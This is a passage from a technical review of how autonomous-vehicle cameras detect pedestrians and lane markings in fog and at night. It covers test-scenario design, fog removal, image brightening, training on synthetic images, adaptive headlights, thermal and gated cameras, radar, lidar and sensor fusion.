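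This is mainly a test of lidar. The paper's new fog model calculates how droplets weaken and reflect laser pulses, while the camera images use CARLA's ordinary fog. Most of the rules that guide the search also come from how lidar behaves. In one case, Apollo turned right and hit a pedestrian who had stepped into the road. Li and colleagues blame the collision on lidar's difficulty with small objects and note that the car did not hit the pedestrian in clear weather. But clear weather removes the fog from both sensors, so showing which one failed would require runs with fog in only one sensor at a time.

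Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. They drove three systems that combine camera and lidar through eight scenarios, ten times each. CARLA's own fog affects only the camera. At a visibility of 50 m, it lowered the pass rates of two of the systems, InterFuser from 82.5% to 76.3% and TF++ from 71.3% to 57.5%. Adding fog to the lidar as well reduced the rates to 50.0% and 41.3%. InterFuser's loss with fog in the camera alone was five runs out of 80, which could be chance. A system without lidar might lose more, since these still had a lidar that worked perfectly when only the camera was affected.

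*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presented Sim-ATAV, an early test program that relied on the camera alone. In the test, a pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles, crosses in front of the car and then turns back. The program varies the pedestrian's speed and clothes, the models and colours of the vehicles, and two starting positions. Fog is either on or off. The paper does not state the visibility in fog or report results with and without fog separately, so it offers no evidence about the effect of fog.

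Tuncali and colleagues' way of choosing tests is more useful. Dividing each continuous setting into four steps gives about 31 billion combinations, but they needed only 47 simulations because they used a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of setting values occurs at least once. For example, a pedestrian in black trousers appears both with and without fog. Starting from the most promising cases, the program then varied the speed and positions to find collisions that the car only just avoided or failed to avoid.

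### A worked set of scenarios

The same idea gives a manageable test plan for pedestrians and lane markings. Three visibilities, three kinds of light, three pedestrian paths, two speeds and two types of marking make 108 combinations, but the nine scenarios below include every pair of settings at least once.

The speeds represent a town street and an unlit country road. With the braking values used earlier and a camera 2 m behind the bumper, the camera must detect the pedestrian from 23 m at 50 km/h and from 49 m at 80 km/h. For these distances, the "left by fog" column gives the share of contrast that remains by day, and the share of headlight light that remains at night after travelling through the fog to the pedestrian and back. The far side is the side of oncoming traffic.

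| Visibility | Light | Speed | Pedestrian | Marking | Left by fog | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | 80 km/h | Crosses from near side | Solid | 100% | Baseline: fog and darkness cannot explain a failure |
| Clear | Night, low beams | 50 km/h | Crosses from far side | Worn, broken | 100% | Low beams light the far side least, and worn paint returns less light |
| Clear | Night, oncoming headlights | 50 km/h | Walks ahead in lane | Solid | 100% | Shows the effect of glare before fog adds halos |
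| 100 m | Day | 50 km/h | Crosses from far side | Solid | 50% | A system that fails here is unfit for fog even at town speed |
| 100 m | Night, low beams | 80 km/h | Walks ahead in lane | Worn, broken | 5% | Combines a long stopping distance with two crossings of the fog |
| 100 m | Night, oncoming headlights | 50 km/h | Crosses from near side | Worn, broken | 25% | Halos may hide both the person and the paint |
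| 50 m | Day | 50 km/h | Walks ahead in lane | Worn, broken | 25% | The car can still stop, but distant dashes fade first |
| 50 m | Night, low beams | 50 km/h | Crosses from near side | Solid | 6% | With a solid line, gaps in the paint cannot explain a lane error |
| 50 m | Night, oncoming headlights | 80 km/h | Crosses from far side | Worn, broken | 0.3% | Timely detection is unrealistic, so the car should already have slowed down |

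Synthetic fog on recorded images is suitable for initial tests of the two daytime fog scenarios. The four nighttime fog scenarios need a simulator that models each headlight as a light source in the fog, although those at 50 km/h can be tested in a real fog chamber instead.

Nine scenarios can expose a failure but not its cause, because several settings change from one row to the next. After a failure, the tester should repeat the run with one setting changed at a time. To claim that the system misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians, the tester still needs 59 runs without a miss in each scenario, or 531 in all. A simulator can produce these quickly, but they count as separate tests only if the pedestrian's build, clothes, speed and starting point vary, because otherwise the simulator may repeat the same run.

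## Improving images and training

When tests show that a system misses pedestrians or lane lines in fog or darkness, engineers can first try to fix the problem in software. The simplest fix is to clean up each image without changing the detector. Retraining the detector takes more work, but it usually reduces errors more and adds no computing time in the car.

### Removing fog from the picture

A fog-removal program reverses the formula for synthetic fog. Solving it for the clear-air brightness gives

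J = (I − A)/t + A

The program has only the foggy image I, so it must estimate the atmospheric light A and the transmission t. The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor picture contains a pixel with almost no brightness in at least one colour. It therefore attributes any brightness in the patch's darkest colour to the veil. A grey road breaks this assumption. Even in clear air, if A is 1 and the road has a brightness of 0.3 in every colour, the simplest version of the method attributes the 0.3 to the veil, sets t to 0.7 and turns the road black.

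Even with perfect estimates, removing the fog amplifies noise. In fog with V = 50 m, the dark pedestrian from the earlier example differs from the road by 3.6 grey levels at 40 m. Dividing by t restores the difference to 40 levels, but it also turns noise of 1 level into 11. At 60 m, the noise grows to 37 levels, almost as much as the restored difference. The result may look clearer to a person, but the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged, and the detector receives a grainy image unlike those it was trained on.

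*FogDrive* compares removing fog from images with training the detector on foggy images. All versions use the YOLOv8m detector on simulated day and night scenes, with 7,188 test images at each fog density. The only targets are vehicles. In clear air, the detector trained on clear images had an mAP50 of 0.692.

| Method | V ≈ 165 m | V ≈ 100 m | V ≈ 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, no fog removal | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
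| Clear-trained detector after dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Clear-trained detector after DehazeFormer, a neural network | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Detector trained on the same fog density | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The dark channel prior recovered 40 to 50% of the loss, and training on fog recovered nearly all of it. Both methods started from the same foggy images, so the gap between them cannot be explained by information that fog erased, which is the reason *FogDrive* gives for the limit of fog removal. At V ≈ 50 m, the fog-trained detector found 59% of the vehicles and the dark channel version found 44%, so the images still contained evidence of vehicles that the dark channel version missed.

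However, the comparison favours training, because the same formula produced the training and test fog, and each fog-trained detector was tested only at the density it had trained on. At V ≈ 100 m, the fog-trained detector even beat the clear-air score, which is unlikely in real fog. *FogDrive* suggests that this happened because fog simplifies the background. The night scenes may also have contributed. The simulated veil depends only on distance, so if the software used a bright A at night, the veil would outline cars that are invisible on a clear night.

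The detector trained on clear images also had no training on dehazed ones. The review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) describes tests on drone images in which two dehazing methods that left artefacts lowered average precision by 3 to 8 points. The differences between methods shrank once the detector was trained on dehazed images.

Making a dehazed image more closely resemble the clear one does not reliably improve detection. After extra training on *FogDrive* images, DehazeFormer scored 10 to 13 decibels better than the dark channel prior on a standard measure of pixel error against the clear image, but its detection results were no better. The dark channel prior distorts colours but strengthens outlines, which probably matter more for detection.

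Fog removal can also make detection worse in clear images. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) used a small detector to find regions of interest, removed fog with extra attention to those regions, and passed the result to a larger detector. With YOLOv5x as the larger detector, mean average precision (mAP) rose from 0.485 to 0.615 in synthetic fog but fell from 0.564 to 0.490 in clear images. With YOLOv8x, mAP fell by only 0.009 in clear images. A simpler fog-removal network, AOD-Net, came within 0.033 of the region-based method in fog and did far better in clear images.

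Kumar and Chadha propose removing fog from images only when the haze exceeds a certain level. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) chooses between a light, a moderate and a complex program according to the estimated fog density, which reduces the average computing time. Both approaches depend on a reliable estimate of the fog.

Lane estimators seem to gain little from fog removal. In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two fog-removal programs with the lane estimator CLRNet on 200 real foggy images. F1 was 50.0% without fog removal, and the programs raised it to 51.6% and 53.2%. They took 5.1 and 7.4 milliseconds per image, respectively, on a powerful desktop graphics card.

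### Brightening dark pictures

Many brightening programs estimate how strongly each part of the scene is lit and divide the picture by that estimate. An area with an estimated illumination of 0.25 becomes four times as bright, and its noise is also multiplied by four. Values pushed above the maximum turn white, which can erase edges in areas that were already bright enough.

Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, measured how brightening dark images affected four detectors of potholes and speed bumps. They simulated darkness by using software to darken daylight photographs and add noise that grew with brightness. The detectors had been trained only on the original photographs. SCI, a small brightening network, then processed every dark picture. The table gives mAP50 before and after brightening.

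| Detector | Dusk | Dusk, brightened | Night | Night, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 | 0.722 | 0.612 | 0.679 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.601 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 | 0.713 | 0.590 | 0.582 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.442 |

At dusk, brightening the images cut mAP50 by 16 to 31%. Without brightening, the detectors had kept about 97% of their clear-image scores, so there was almost no loss to recover. At night, brightening helped two detectors and hurt the other two, so a supplier's result with one detector does not show how brightening will affect another.

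Eje and colleagues also tried a simple switch that processes each picture according to its average brightness. It leaves bright pictures unchanged, moderately brightens dim ones, and removes noise from very dark ones before strongly brightening them. The switch recovered 71 to 90% of the loss at dusk. In the darkest condition, however, all four detectors did worse with it than with plain brightening, and three did worse than with no processing. The noise removal may have erased faint detail along with the noise.

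Average brightness is also a crude measure of visibility in a driving scene, because fog raises it without making anything easier to see. When Eje and colleagues brightened pictures containing simulated dust haze, the pictures turned completely white.

Image enhancement takes considerable computing time on a small computer. On a Jetson Nano, noise removal and strong brightening took 36 milliseconds per picture and slowed YOLOv8n from 25.8 to 13.5 pictures a second, which is too slow for a camera that takes 20 a second.

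The method used to simulate darkness in a test can change the result more than brightening the images does. In an early trial, Eje and colleagues darkened the images with a simple shift in brightness, and YOLOv8n's mAP50 at "dusk" fell to 0.056, compared with 0.855 under the later method.

Results on real night images support the same caution. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides matching day and night images and measures how well detectors find cars in them. A YOLOv11 trained on everyday photographs had an AP50 of 0.316 at night, and only one of the brightening methods tested, SNR-Aware, improved on that. SNR-Aware had been trained on the dataset's own day and night pairs, so its training images came from the same camera and kind of road as the test images.

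In *UHD Low-Light Image Enhancement via Real-Time Enhancement Methods with Clifford Information Fusion* (2026), YOLOv10x detected 427 people in a set of 4K night images without brightening, 507 after one existing method brightened them and 431 after another, with almost the same average confidence. The detections were not checked against labels, so some of the 80 extra people in the 507 count may be false alarms.

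### Training on fog and night images

Real recordings are the most reliable training material because they contain actual droplets and noise. In Wang and colleagues' Beijing recordings, a detector trained on real adverse images scored much higher for cars in real fog than one trained on clear images. Real adverse images are scarce and expensive to label, however, whereas synthetic fog and generated night scenes reuse the labels of clear daytime images.

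Nie, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of training lane detectors on synthetic fog in *Foggy Lane Dataset Synthesized from Monocular Images for Lane Detection Algorithms*. They estimated depth from single CULane images, generated fog at three densities, and added about 49,600 foggy images to the 88,880 in the training set. The table shows F1 scores for the lane-detection model SCNN. Its real images come from VIL-100, another lane dataset, with 100 per scene.

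| Test images | Trained on CULane | Trained with synthetic fog as well |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog, light | 74.65% | 86.65% |
| Synthetic fog, medium | 51.41% | 81.53% |
| Synthetic fog, heavy | 11.09% | 70.41% |
| Real fog, scene 1 | 59.13% | 66.82% |
| Real fog, scene 2 | 57.01% | 59.44% |
| Real fog, scene 3 | 40.15% | 46.08% |
| Night, no fog added | 64.85% | 65.08% |

The FoggyLane paper (Zhang et al.) gives the starting score in light fog as 76.65%, but the original table gives 74.65%, so the gain is 12 points, not 10. In real fog, the gains were only 2 to 8 points. The real fog was mostly thin, which left less room for improvement, but the larger gain in the first test is probably also partly due to testing on the same kind of fog as in training. The extra images made almost no difference in night scenes.

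They also made the estimator detect more lines that were not there. CULane's crossroad images contain no labelled lines, so every detection counts as a false alarm, and these rose from 2,704 to 3,004. On 182 unlabelled foggy photographs from the internet, detections rose from 33 to 118. Nie and colleagues treat this as an improvement, but many of the extra detections could be false, and there are no labels to check them against.

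The fog levels do not correspond to visibility distances in metres, because the depth estimates are relative to each image. The printed formula makes the fog thinner as the density setting rises, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. Reproducing the images therefore requires the original code.

Training on all three densities gave the best result at each one, but it used three times as many foggy images as training on a single density. *FogDrive* controlled for this difference in its tests of 3D vehicle detectors that use lidar. In four of six comparisons, training on a mixture with about the same number of scenes beat training on light or dense fog alone. In the other two, a lidar-only detector did better in moderate fog after training on light fog alone, and a camera–lidar detector did best in dense fog after training on dense fog alone.

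In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that images made with the simple fog formula or with real-time graphics do not imitate how a camera forms an image, which makes it harder for models trained on them to transfer to real fog. They instead simulate the imaging process from end to end.

Generative models can also make training images, including by turning day into night. Zhao and colleagues use a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. An outline of the original scene guides the model, and the lane labels strengthen that outline where the paint is visible. A text prompt sets the weather, and a second pass changes the lighting for night and dusk. None of the networks needs further training.

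The experiment compares two versions of CLRNet trained on the same number of images. One trained only on CULane images, and the other on a mixture of clear images and generated images of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. On 200 real images per condition, training with generated images raised F1 from 50.0% to 65.6% in fog and from 22.5% to 60.0% at night. The gain in fog was about five times the gain from the better fog-removal program, and it required no extra computing time in the car.

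The night gain probably overstates the benefit for a production system whose engineers already have real night images to train on. CLRNet scores about 75% on CULane's night images when it trains on the full dataset, which includes night driving. The comparison version's starting score of 22.5% suggests that it trained only on CULane's "normal" scenes, although a different camera could also have lowered the score.

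Results on generated test images are too optimistic. The same estimator scored 85.4% in fog and 91.6% at night on those images. In the real images, many of the lines counted as correct are only roughly placed. F1 there, across all conditions, rose only from 21.6% to 27.5% at the stricter overlap limit of 0.75.

Extra clear-weather images cannot replace images of fog or darkness in training. When Zhao and colleagues trained on six times as many normal images, F1 stayed at about 58% on generated fog and fell from 70% to 63% on generated night scenes. *DarkDriving* reports a similar effect in real darkness, where a detector with extra training on the dataset's daytime images scored 0.166, about half the score of the version without that training. Bad-weather images also have diminishing returns. Pettersen and Zhu found that further rounds of training slightly lowered their result.

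### Joint training and unlabelled images

Images that look better to people are not always easier for a detector to use. Joint training addresses this by combining the enhancement program and the detector into one network and adjusting both to reduce detection errors. *AMIEOD* (2026) describes several designs for low light. Some sharpen the image at several scales, some choose settings for ordinary image filters, and one combines the enhanced image with the original so the detector can still use details that enhancement damages.

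IA-YOLO is a well-known example of the filter approach. A small network takes a copy of the picture reduced to 256 × 256 pixels and sets the strength of six filters, including fog removal, contrast and sharpening. The filtered picture then goes to YOLOv3. The small network adds little computation because it processes only the reduced copy. However, it chooses one group of settings for the whole picture, and a dark pedestrian beside bright headlights may need different settings from the rest of the scene.

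*Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) compared IA-YOLO with ordinary YOLO on ten dashboard-camera clips of pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The clips had no labels, so the test was whether detections persisted. Once a detector reported a person with a confidence of at least 0.3, that person's confidence had to stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. Ordinary YOLO failed this test in all four foggy clips and two of the six night clips, while IA-YOLO passed in all ten.

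This is encouraging evidence of steadier detection, but it is a weak test of safety because a detector that misses the pedestrian in every frame, or reports the same false pedestrian in every frame, also satisfies the rule. Ten clips are also too few to establish a low miss rate. A convincing test would use labelled pedestrians and compare IA-YOLO with an ordinary detector trained on the same fog and night images, because the training images alone might explain the gain.

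Domain adaptation uses unlabelled fog or night images. In one common method, a second network learns to tell foggy images from clear ones using the detector's internal features, while the detector learns to make its features for the two indistinguishable. In another, the detector labels the new images itself and trains on its highest-confidence boxes. This can reinforce its mistakes. If it finds only 40% of the distant pedestrians, the next round of training treats the other 60% as background.

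A second sensor on the car that records the training data can supply better labels. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which a teacher network takes both infrared and ordinary images and trains a student network that takes only the ordinary ones, so the production car needs no infrared camera. The method fails where the ordinary image contains no trace of the pedestrian, because the student's output can then only be a guess based on the surroundings.

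In tests by Abedi and colleagues on Foggy Cityscapes, training on labelled foggy images raised RF-DETR's average precision for people by only 4.4 points in thin fog. Adaptation without labels would rarely beat training with them, so its gain would probably be no larger. In denser fog the possible gain is larger, because a detector trained on clear images loses more precision.

### Raw data and several frames

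An ordinary camera picture has already lost information, because the camera's processor removes noise, changes the brightness of dark and light tones, and rounds the result, usually to 256 levels per colour. In the earlier night example, a pedestrian's shins produced 50 electrons per pixel, and this rounding turned them black. Raw data with 4,096 levels has a step of about 7 electrons, so the shins are about 7 levels above black.

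Most cameras reduce this loss by using more of their levels for dark tones. Raw data should therefore help most when oncoming headlights force a short exposure and the pedestrian is very dark. Tesla's photon-counting claim is about raw data. Raw data does not necessarily take up more memory, because each pixel records only one colour. The main drawback is that a detector built for ordinary pictures must be retrained for raw data, and may need retraining for another sensor with different noise and colours.

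Averaging several aligned frames can reduce noise further. Averaging k frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √k, so four frames double it. Alignment is difficult because objects move between frames, and the software has to estimate their motion from noisy images. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 40 m ahead, moves almost 3 pixels between frames at 20 frames per second, or about 8 pixels over four frames. Averaging without correcting for this motion would smear the pedestrian's legs.

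A detector can instead combine the features it extracts from each frame, which tolerates small alignment errors better. With either method, the full benefit of four frames comes 150 milliseconds after the first frame, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 2 m. In daytime fog, combining several frames reduces noise but does not remove the veil of scattered light, which can change between frames as the fog drifts.

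These figures are theoretical limits. To show a real gain in pedestrian detection, a supplier should test the same scenes with and without raw data or extra frames and report the miss rate at each distance.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice between improving the images and improving the training depends on whether the sensor recorded the pedestrian or lane line. To find out, a tester can save raw frames from the distance at which detection fails, mark the target's position, and compare the average pixel values of the target and the background beside it to see if they differ by more than noise alone would produce. If they do, the tester then follows the signal through the processing steps to find where it is lost.

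| Finding | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The detector places a correct box but discards it | Low confidence score | Fog or night training images, or a lower threshold if false alarms allow |
| The target is visible in the ordinary picture, but there is no box at any threshold | Unfamiliar images | Fog or night training images, or enhancement if nobody can retrain the detector |
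| The target is visible in raw data but not in the ordinary picture | The camera's processing | Different exposure or tone settings, or raw input |
| The target appears only after averaging several frames | Noise | Multi-frame detection, if the car has time to wait |
| The target appears in none of these | Too little signal reached the sensor | More light, another sensor or a lower speed |

In the last case, a network can still produce a convincing picture or a smooth lane line by guessing from the surroundings. The guess may be right about a straight road, but it cannot show whether a pedestrian is standing on the road.

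The earlier night example illustrates this limit. At 100 m, a pedestrian in dark clothes stands entirely above the low beams' cut-off and yields about 0.24 electrons per pixel. The body covers roughly 150 pixels, which gives a total of 36 electrons, but the noise is about 49 electrons when the software compares the body with an equal area of background. At 40 m, the signal from the chest alone was seven times the noise. To reach that ratio at 100 m, the software would need about 90 perfectly aligned frames, or 4.5 seconds of video. A car at 100 km/h travels 125 m in that time, so it would reach the pedestrian before the software had enough frames.

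## Adding light, clearer markings or other sensors

If the camera recorded no trace of a pedestrian, the car needs more light or another sensor. Each addition helps with only some targets. A thermal camera can detect a person in fog but not a painted line. A stored map can supply the line's position, but it can't locate pedestrians.

### Adaptive headlights

An adaptive driving beam keeps the high beams on and darkens only the part that would dazzle other drivers. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) compares the headlamp to a coarse video projector. The car's camera detects other vehicles, and the headlamp switches off the pixels that would light them.

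In the earlier night example, the dark pedestrian at 100 m stood above the low beams' cut-off and produced 36 electrons in total, against noise of about 49. If the adaptive beam sent 10,000 candela towards the person instead of 300, the total would rise to about 1,200 electrons and the noise only to about 60, so one frame would be enough instead of about 90.

Measured gains are more modest. *Analysis of Detection Distances and Road Safety of Modern Headlamps* (Hinterwaelder, Hamm and Kobbert, 2022) found that an adaptive beam with 24 segments increased detection distance by at least 44% without measurably increasing glare for oncoming traffic. The paper equates a gain of 28 m with about 1.27 s of extra time at 80 km/h. If that 28 m gain corresponds to the 44% increase, detection distance rose from about 64 m to 92 m. With the braking values used earlier, this would raise the highest safe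 speed from 94 to 116 km/h.

AAA compared headlights built to European and US specifications. With another vehicle nearby, the European adaptive high beam cast up to 86% more light on the road than the US low beam. But the total light a camera collects from a pedestrian falls with the fourth power of distance, so with 86% more light, the camera collects the same amount from a pedestrian only 17% farther away.

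Crash data support better headlights in general, but not yet adaptive ones. According to IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven’t increased* (2025), cars with headlights rated good for visibility had 23% fewer night-time pedestrian crashes and 19% fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes than cars with headlights rated poor. *Light where it matters* estimates that the single-vehicle crashes fall by 4.6% (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.0%) for each step up the four-grade rating scale. The three steps from poor to good would then reduce them by about 13%, so the 19% may be somewhat high.

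Better headlights may help human drivers more than they help cameras. In IIHS's night braking tests, the two cars that performed worst on low beams, a Honda CR-V and a Volvo XC40, both had headlights rated good. The best evidence that more light helps cameras comes from Kidd and Spivey's tests with a dummy dressed in black, where switching to high beams made two of the three cars brake harder.

The darkened part of an adaptive beam also reduces the light on pedestrians within it. A 2-degree gap is 3.5 m wide at an oncoming car 100 m away and 1.7 m wide at half that distance, so a person crossing between the two cars may get no more light than from low beams. The system also has to detect the other car in time. In a test described in *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), drivers noticed oncoming vehicles an average of 1.7 s before a camera system did. In that time, the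 distance between two approaching cars, each travelling at 80 km/h, shrinks by 76 m. In dense fog, the software should switch to low beams to limit backscatter.

NHTSA (2022) changed the US lighting standard, FMVSS 108, to allow adaptive beams, and in December 2024 it rejected petitions to reconsider the rule. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA révisera les normes américaines sur les phares* explains that the agency wrote its own technical requirements instead of adopting those used elsewhere, which limited uptake. IIHS counted no cars with adaptive beams on the US market at the end of 2024. Some newer Tesla and Rivian models now have them, according to Land Line's *NHTSA looks to dim headlight glare*.

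In October 2026 NHTSA announced that it would rewrite the standard through negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of interested parties works out recommendations. Shepardson (2026), in *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare*, reports that the committee will have up to 18 members and that the agency will examine glare, automatic high beams, and the height and aim of headlamps. The agency will also consider aligning the standard with international ones, which could remove the main obstacle to adaptive beams. Public comments were due by 9 November.

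Tesla objected that vehicle manufacturers would have only two seats. Asianet Newsable reports that the company also wants the rules to account for cameras that detect several kinds of object, including pedestrians. A system using these cameras could aim extra light at a person only after the camera had detected them, so it could confirm a weak detection but not reveal someone the camera had missed.

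### Better paint and road lighting

In the Florida recordings of production cars, lane-keeping failures were associated with faded paint and low contrast. But the comparison is between different roads, so it doesn't show how much a given improvement in the paint would help. The formulas used earlier give rough limits on that benefit.

Widening a line from 10 to 15 cm gives the camera 50% more pixels of paint at every distance. If the software averages all of them, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 22%. In daytime fog, contrast shrinks so quickly with distance that this adds at most about 3 m of range when the visibility V is 50 m, and 7 m when V is 100 m.

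More reflective glass beads help only when headlights shine on them. Suppose a repainted line reflects twice as much of the headlights' light back to the camera. On a clear night, it is as bright at 42 m as the old line was at 30 m. In night fog with V = 50 m, that distance falls to 34 m, because the fog dims the light on its way to the line and back.

Road lighting does more for distant paint, because its strength does not depend on the car's distance. If street lamps give 10 lux on the road, and the paint reflects 50% of this light and the asphalt 15%, then at 50 m the lamps raise the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt to about 4.5 times what the headlights produce alone. The ratio of their brightness falls from 5:1 to under 4:1, but on a dark road the camera's problem is too little light rather than too little contrast. In fog, each lamp also adds a halo, which can cancel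 some of the gain.

Road lighting is a less reliable aid for detecting pedestrians, since its effect in Kidd and Spivey's tests depended on the dummy's clothing.

### A map in place of missing paint

A stored map contains the lane's shape, so the car can follow the lane where fog hides the paint. But the software must locate the car to within about 10 cm, and ordinary satellite positioning can be metres off. Correction signals reduce that error, and the software can also align the map with any paint the camera still detects nearby.

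Suppose fog hides everything beyond 20 m, and a bend with a radius of 300 m begins there. An estimator that extends the visible lines straight ahead is 1.5 m off at 50 m. The map removes that error because it contains the bend, but the error in aligning the map with the near paint remains. That error is 26 cm at 50 m, given the 5 cm errors at 6 m and 20 m used earlier.

The map will show the lane in the wrong place if road workers have moved it since the survey. Lane markings near the car can reveal the change, but perhaps only when the car is already close to it. A map can also show where pedestrians often cross, which is a reason to slow down, but it cannot show whether anyone is crossing now.

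### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it needs no headlights. The wavelengths it detects, roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, are more than ten times as long as those of visible light, and small fog droplets scatter them less. This advantage shrinks in fog with larger droplets.

*Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) tested thermal cameras in the PAVIN fog chamber. A pedestrian stood 10, 15, 20 or 25 m from four cameras with different angles of view. The detector, YOLOv5s, had been trained only on ordinary photographs. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four distances.

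| Visibility | 18° lens | 30° lens | 60° lens | 90° lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0–22% | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 m | 59–100% | 29–84% | 0–40% | 0% |
| 13 m | 91–100% | 57–100% | 2–58% | 0–12% |
| 14 m | 96–100% | 100% | 10–91% | 0–8% |
| 16–20 m | 100% | 100% | 96–100% | 0–46% |
| 51–160 m | 100% | 100% | 92–100% | 30–100% |

When visibility was 13 m, the 18-degree camera detected the pedestrian 25 m away in every image. At that distance, an ordinary camera would have had about 0.3% of the pedestrian's contrast left. But as visibility fell from 13 to 10 m, detection dropped sharply with every lens that had detected the pedestrian at all.

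The lens matters so much partly because it determines how large a person appears in the image. At 25 m, an adult is about 137 pixels tall with the 18-degree lens and 22 with the 90-degree one. But at 10 m, the 18-degree camera covers a strip only 3.2 m wide, so a pedestrian about to step off the kerb may be outside its view.

Rivera Velázquez and colleagues counted any box in the area around the pedestrian as a detection, whatever its class or confidence score, so some of these detections might not trigger the brakes in a car. However, the warm hall made detection harder than it would be on a cold night, because a person stands out less against a warm background. The camera's manufacturer employed three of the paper's nine authors.

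Duthon, Edelstein and colleagues (2022), in *Quadsight® Vision System in Adverse Weather*, used the same chamber to test a commercial system with two visible-light and two thermal cameras. Employees of the system's maker were again among the paper's authors. The researchers placed a pedestrian and an electric car 10, 17 and 25 m away, by day and night. The thermal contrast of heated targets stayed nearly the same at visibilities of 50 and 20 m and dropped at 10 m, while visible-light contrast fell markedly when visibility was below 50 m. Darkness worsened detection with the visible-light cameras but not with the thermal ones.

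The fog in that test had an average droplet size of only 0.8 micrometres, which favours thermal cameras, so results in fog with larger droplets would also be useful to a buyer. In dense fog, the system detected the electric car less reliably than the pedestrian, because a parked electric car is almost as cool as its surroundings. Lane paint is also hard for thermal cameras to detect, because it is usually close to the temperature of the asphalt.

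### Gated near-infrared cameras

A gated camera sends out a short flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. Light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel to a pedestrian 50 m away and back. If the shutter opens after 267 nanoseconds and closes after 400, the camera records only light returning from between 40 and 60 m away, which excludes the bright light that droplets just ahead of the car scatter back.

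In the fog-chamber tests described earlier, Bijelic and colleagues also compared a gated camera with an ordinary one, and the gated camera performed better.

Gating removes the veil but does not restore the light lost on the way. If near-infrared light fades about as fast as visible light, fog with V = 100 m transmits 5% of the flash over the 100 m round trip to a pedestrian 50 m away. With V = 50 m, it transmits only 0.25%. A stronger flash can make up for some of this loss, within the limits of eye safety. Gating helps less by day because sunlight also enters while the shutter is open.

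### Radar and lidar in the same fog

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of most fog droplets. Lidar uses laser pulses with a wavelength close to that of visible light, so fog weakens them about as much as it weakens headlight beams.

Weihmayr and colleagues tested radar and lidar on the adult dummy in the CARISSMA hall, then fitted a model that predicts the maximum detection distance for a given sensor and weather. The radar stayed largely robust, while fog sharply reduced the lidar's range.

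According to the model's loss formulas, when visibility is 20 m, a radar echo from 44 m away loses about 13% of its power to the fog, while a lidar pulse weakens by a factor of about 20 million over the same round trip.

Solving the fitted model with its published values gives a lidar range of about 187 m in clear air, 22 m at V = 20 m and 9 m at V = 6 m. The 22 m range is just short of the 23 m needed to stop from 50 km/h. These ranges are for a single laser point, but Weihmayr and colleagues required ten points on the dummy to count a detection, so the usable range is likely to be shorter.

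One of their coefficients needs caution. To match the measurements, they multiplied the lidar's fog loss γ by 0.199, as if fog did much less harm than theory predicts. But their equation reduces the received power by a factor of

10^(−γd/1000)

with γ in decibels per kilometre and d in metres. The usual conversion for a pulse that travels there and back is 10^(−γd/5000). The printed exponent is five times as large, and 0.199 is almost exactly one fifth. The coefficient probably corrects the equation and is therefore poor evidence that fog affects lidar less than expected.

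Droplets also reflect laser pulses back to the lidar, which produces false points in empty air. Weihmayr and colleagues removed these by repeating each measurement without the dummy and subtracting the result. A car on the road can't do this, so its software has to separate a person from the false points another way.

The radar's detection rule was much easier to meet, since it required only a single recurring point, which shows that something is there but not that it is a person. Radar also separates neighbouring objects poorly. If it can only distinguish directions at least 2 degrees apart, a pedestrian 50 m away and less than 1.7 m to the side of a parked car may merge with the car, unless distance or speed separates the two. Radar does not detect lane paint. Lidar can, because paint reflects more of the pulse than asphalt does, but in fog it fails to detect distant lines, as a camera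 does.

### Combining sensors whose reliability changes

Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate. For a measured quantity such as distance, a standard method weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. In an earlier example, a camera missed a pedestrian's faint shoes in fog and estimated a distance of 47 m instead of 40 m. Suppose the radar measures 40 m with a typical error of 0.5 m. If the software still uses the camera's clear-weather error of 1 m, the combined estimate is 41.4 m. If it instead uses 5 m to account for the fog, the estimate is 40.1 m.

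Weighting the sensors wrongly does more harm when the software has to decide whether a pedestrian is there at all. Suppose a radar echo makes a pedestrian 50% likely and the camera reports nobody. If the camera detects 95% of pedestrians in clear air and gives false alarms in 1% of empty scenes, its report lowers the probability to about 5%. If fog cuts the detection rate to 20%, the probability should fall only to about 45%. Software that still uses the clear-weather rate in fog will calculate 5% and can dismiss a pedestrian who is there.

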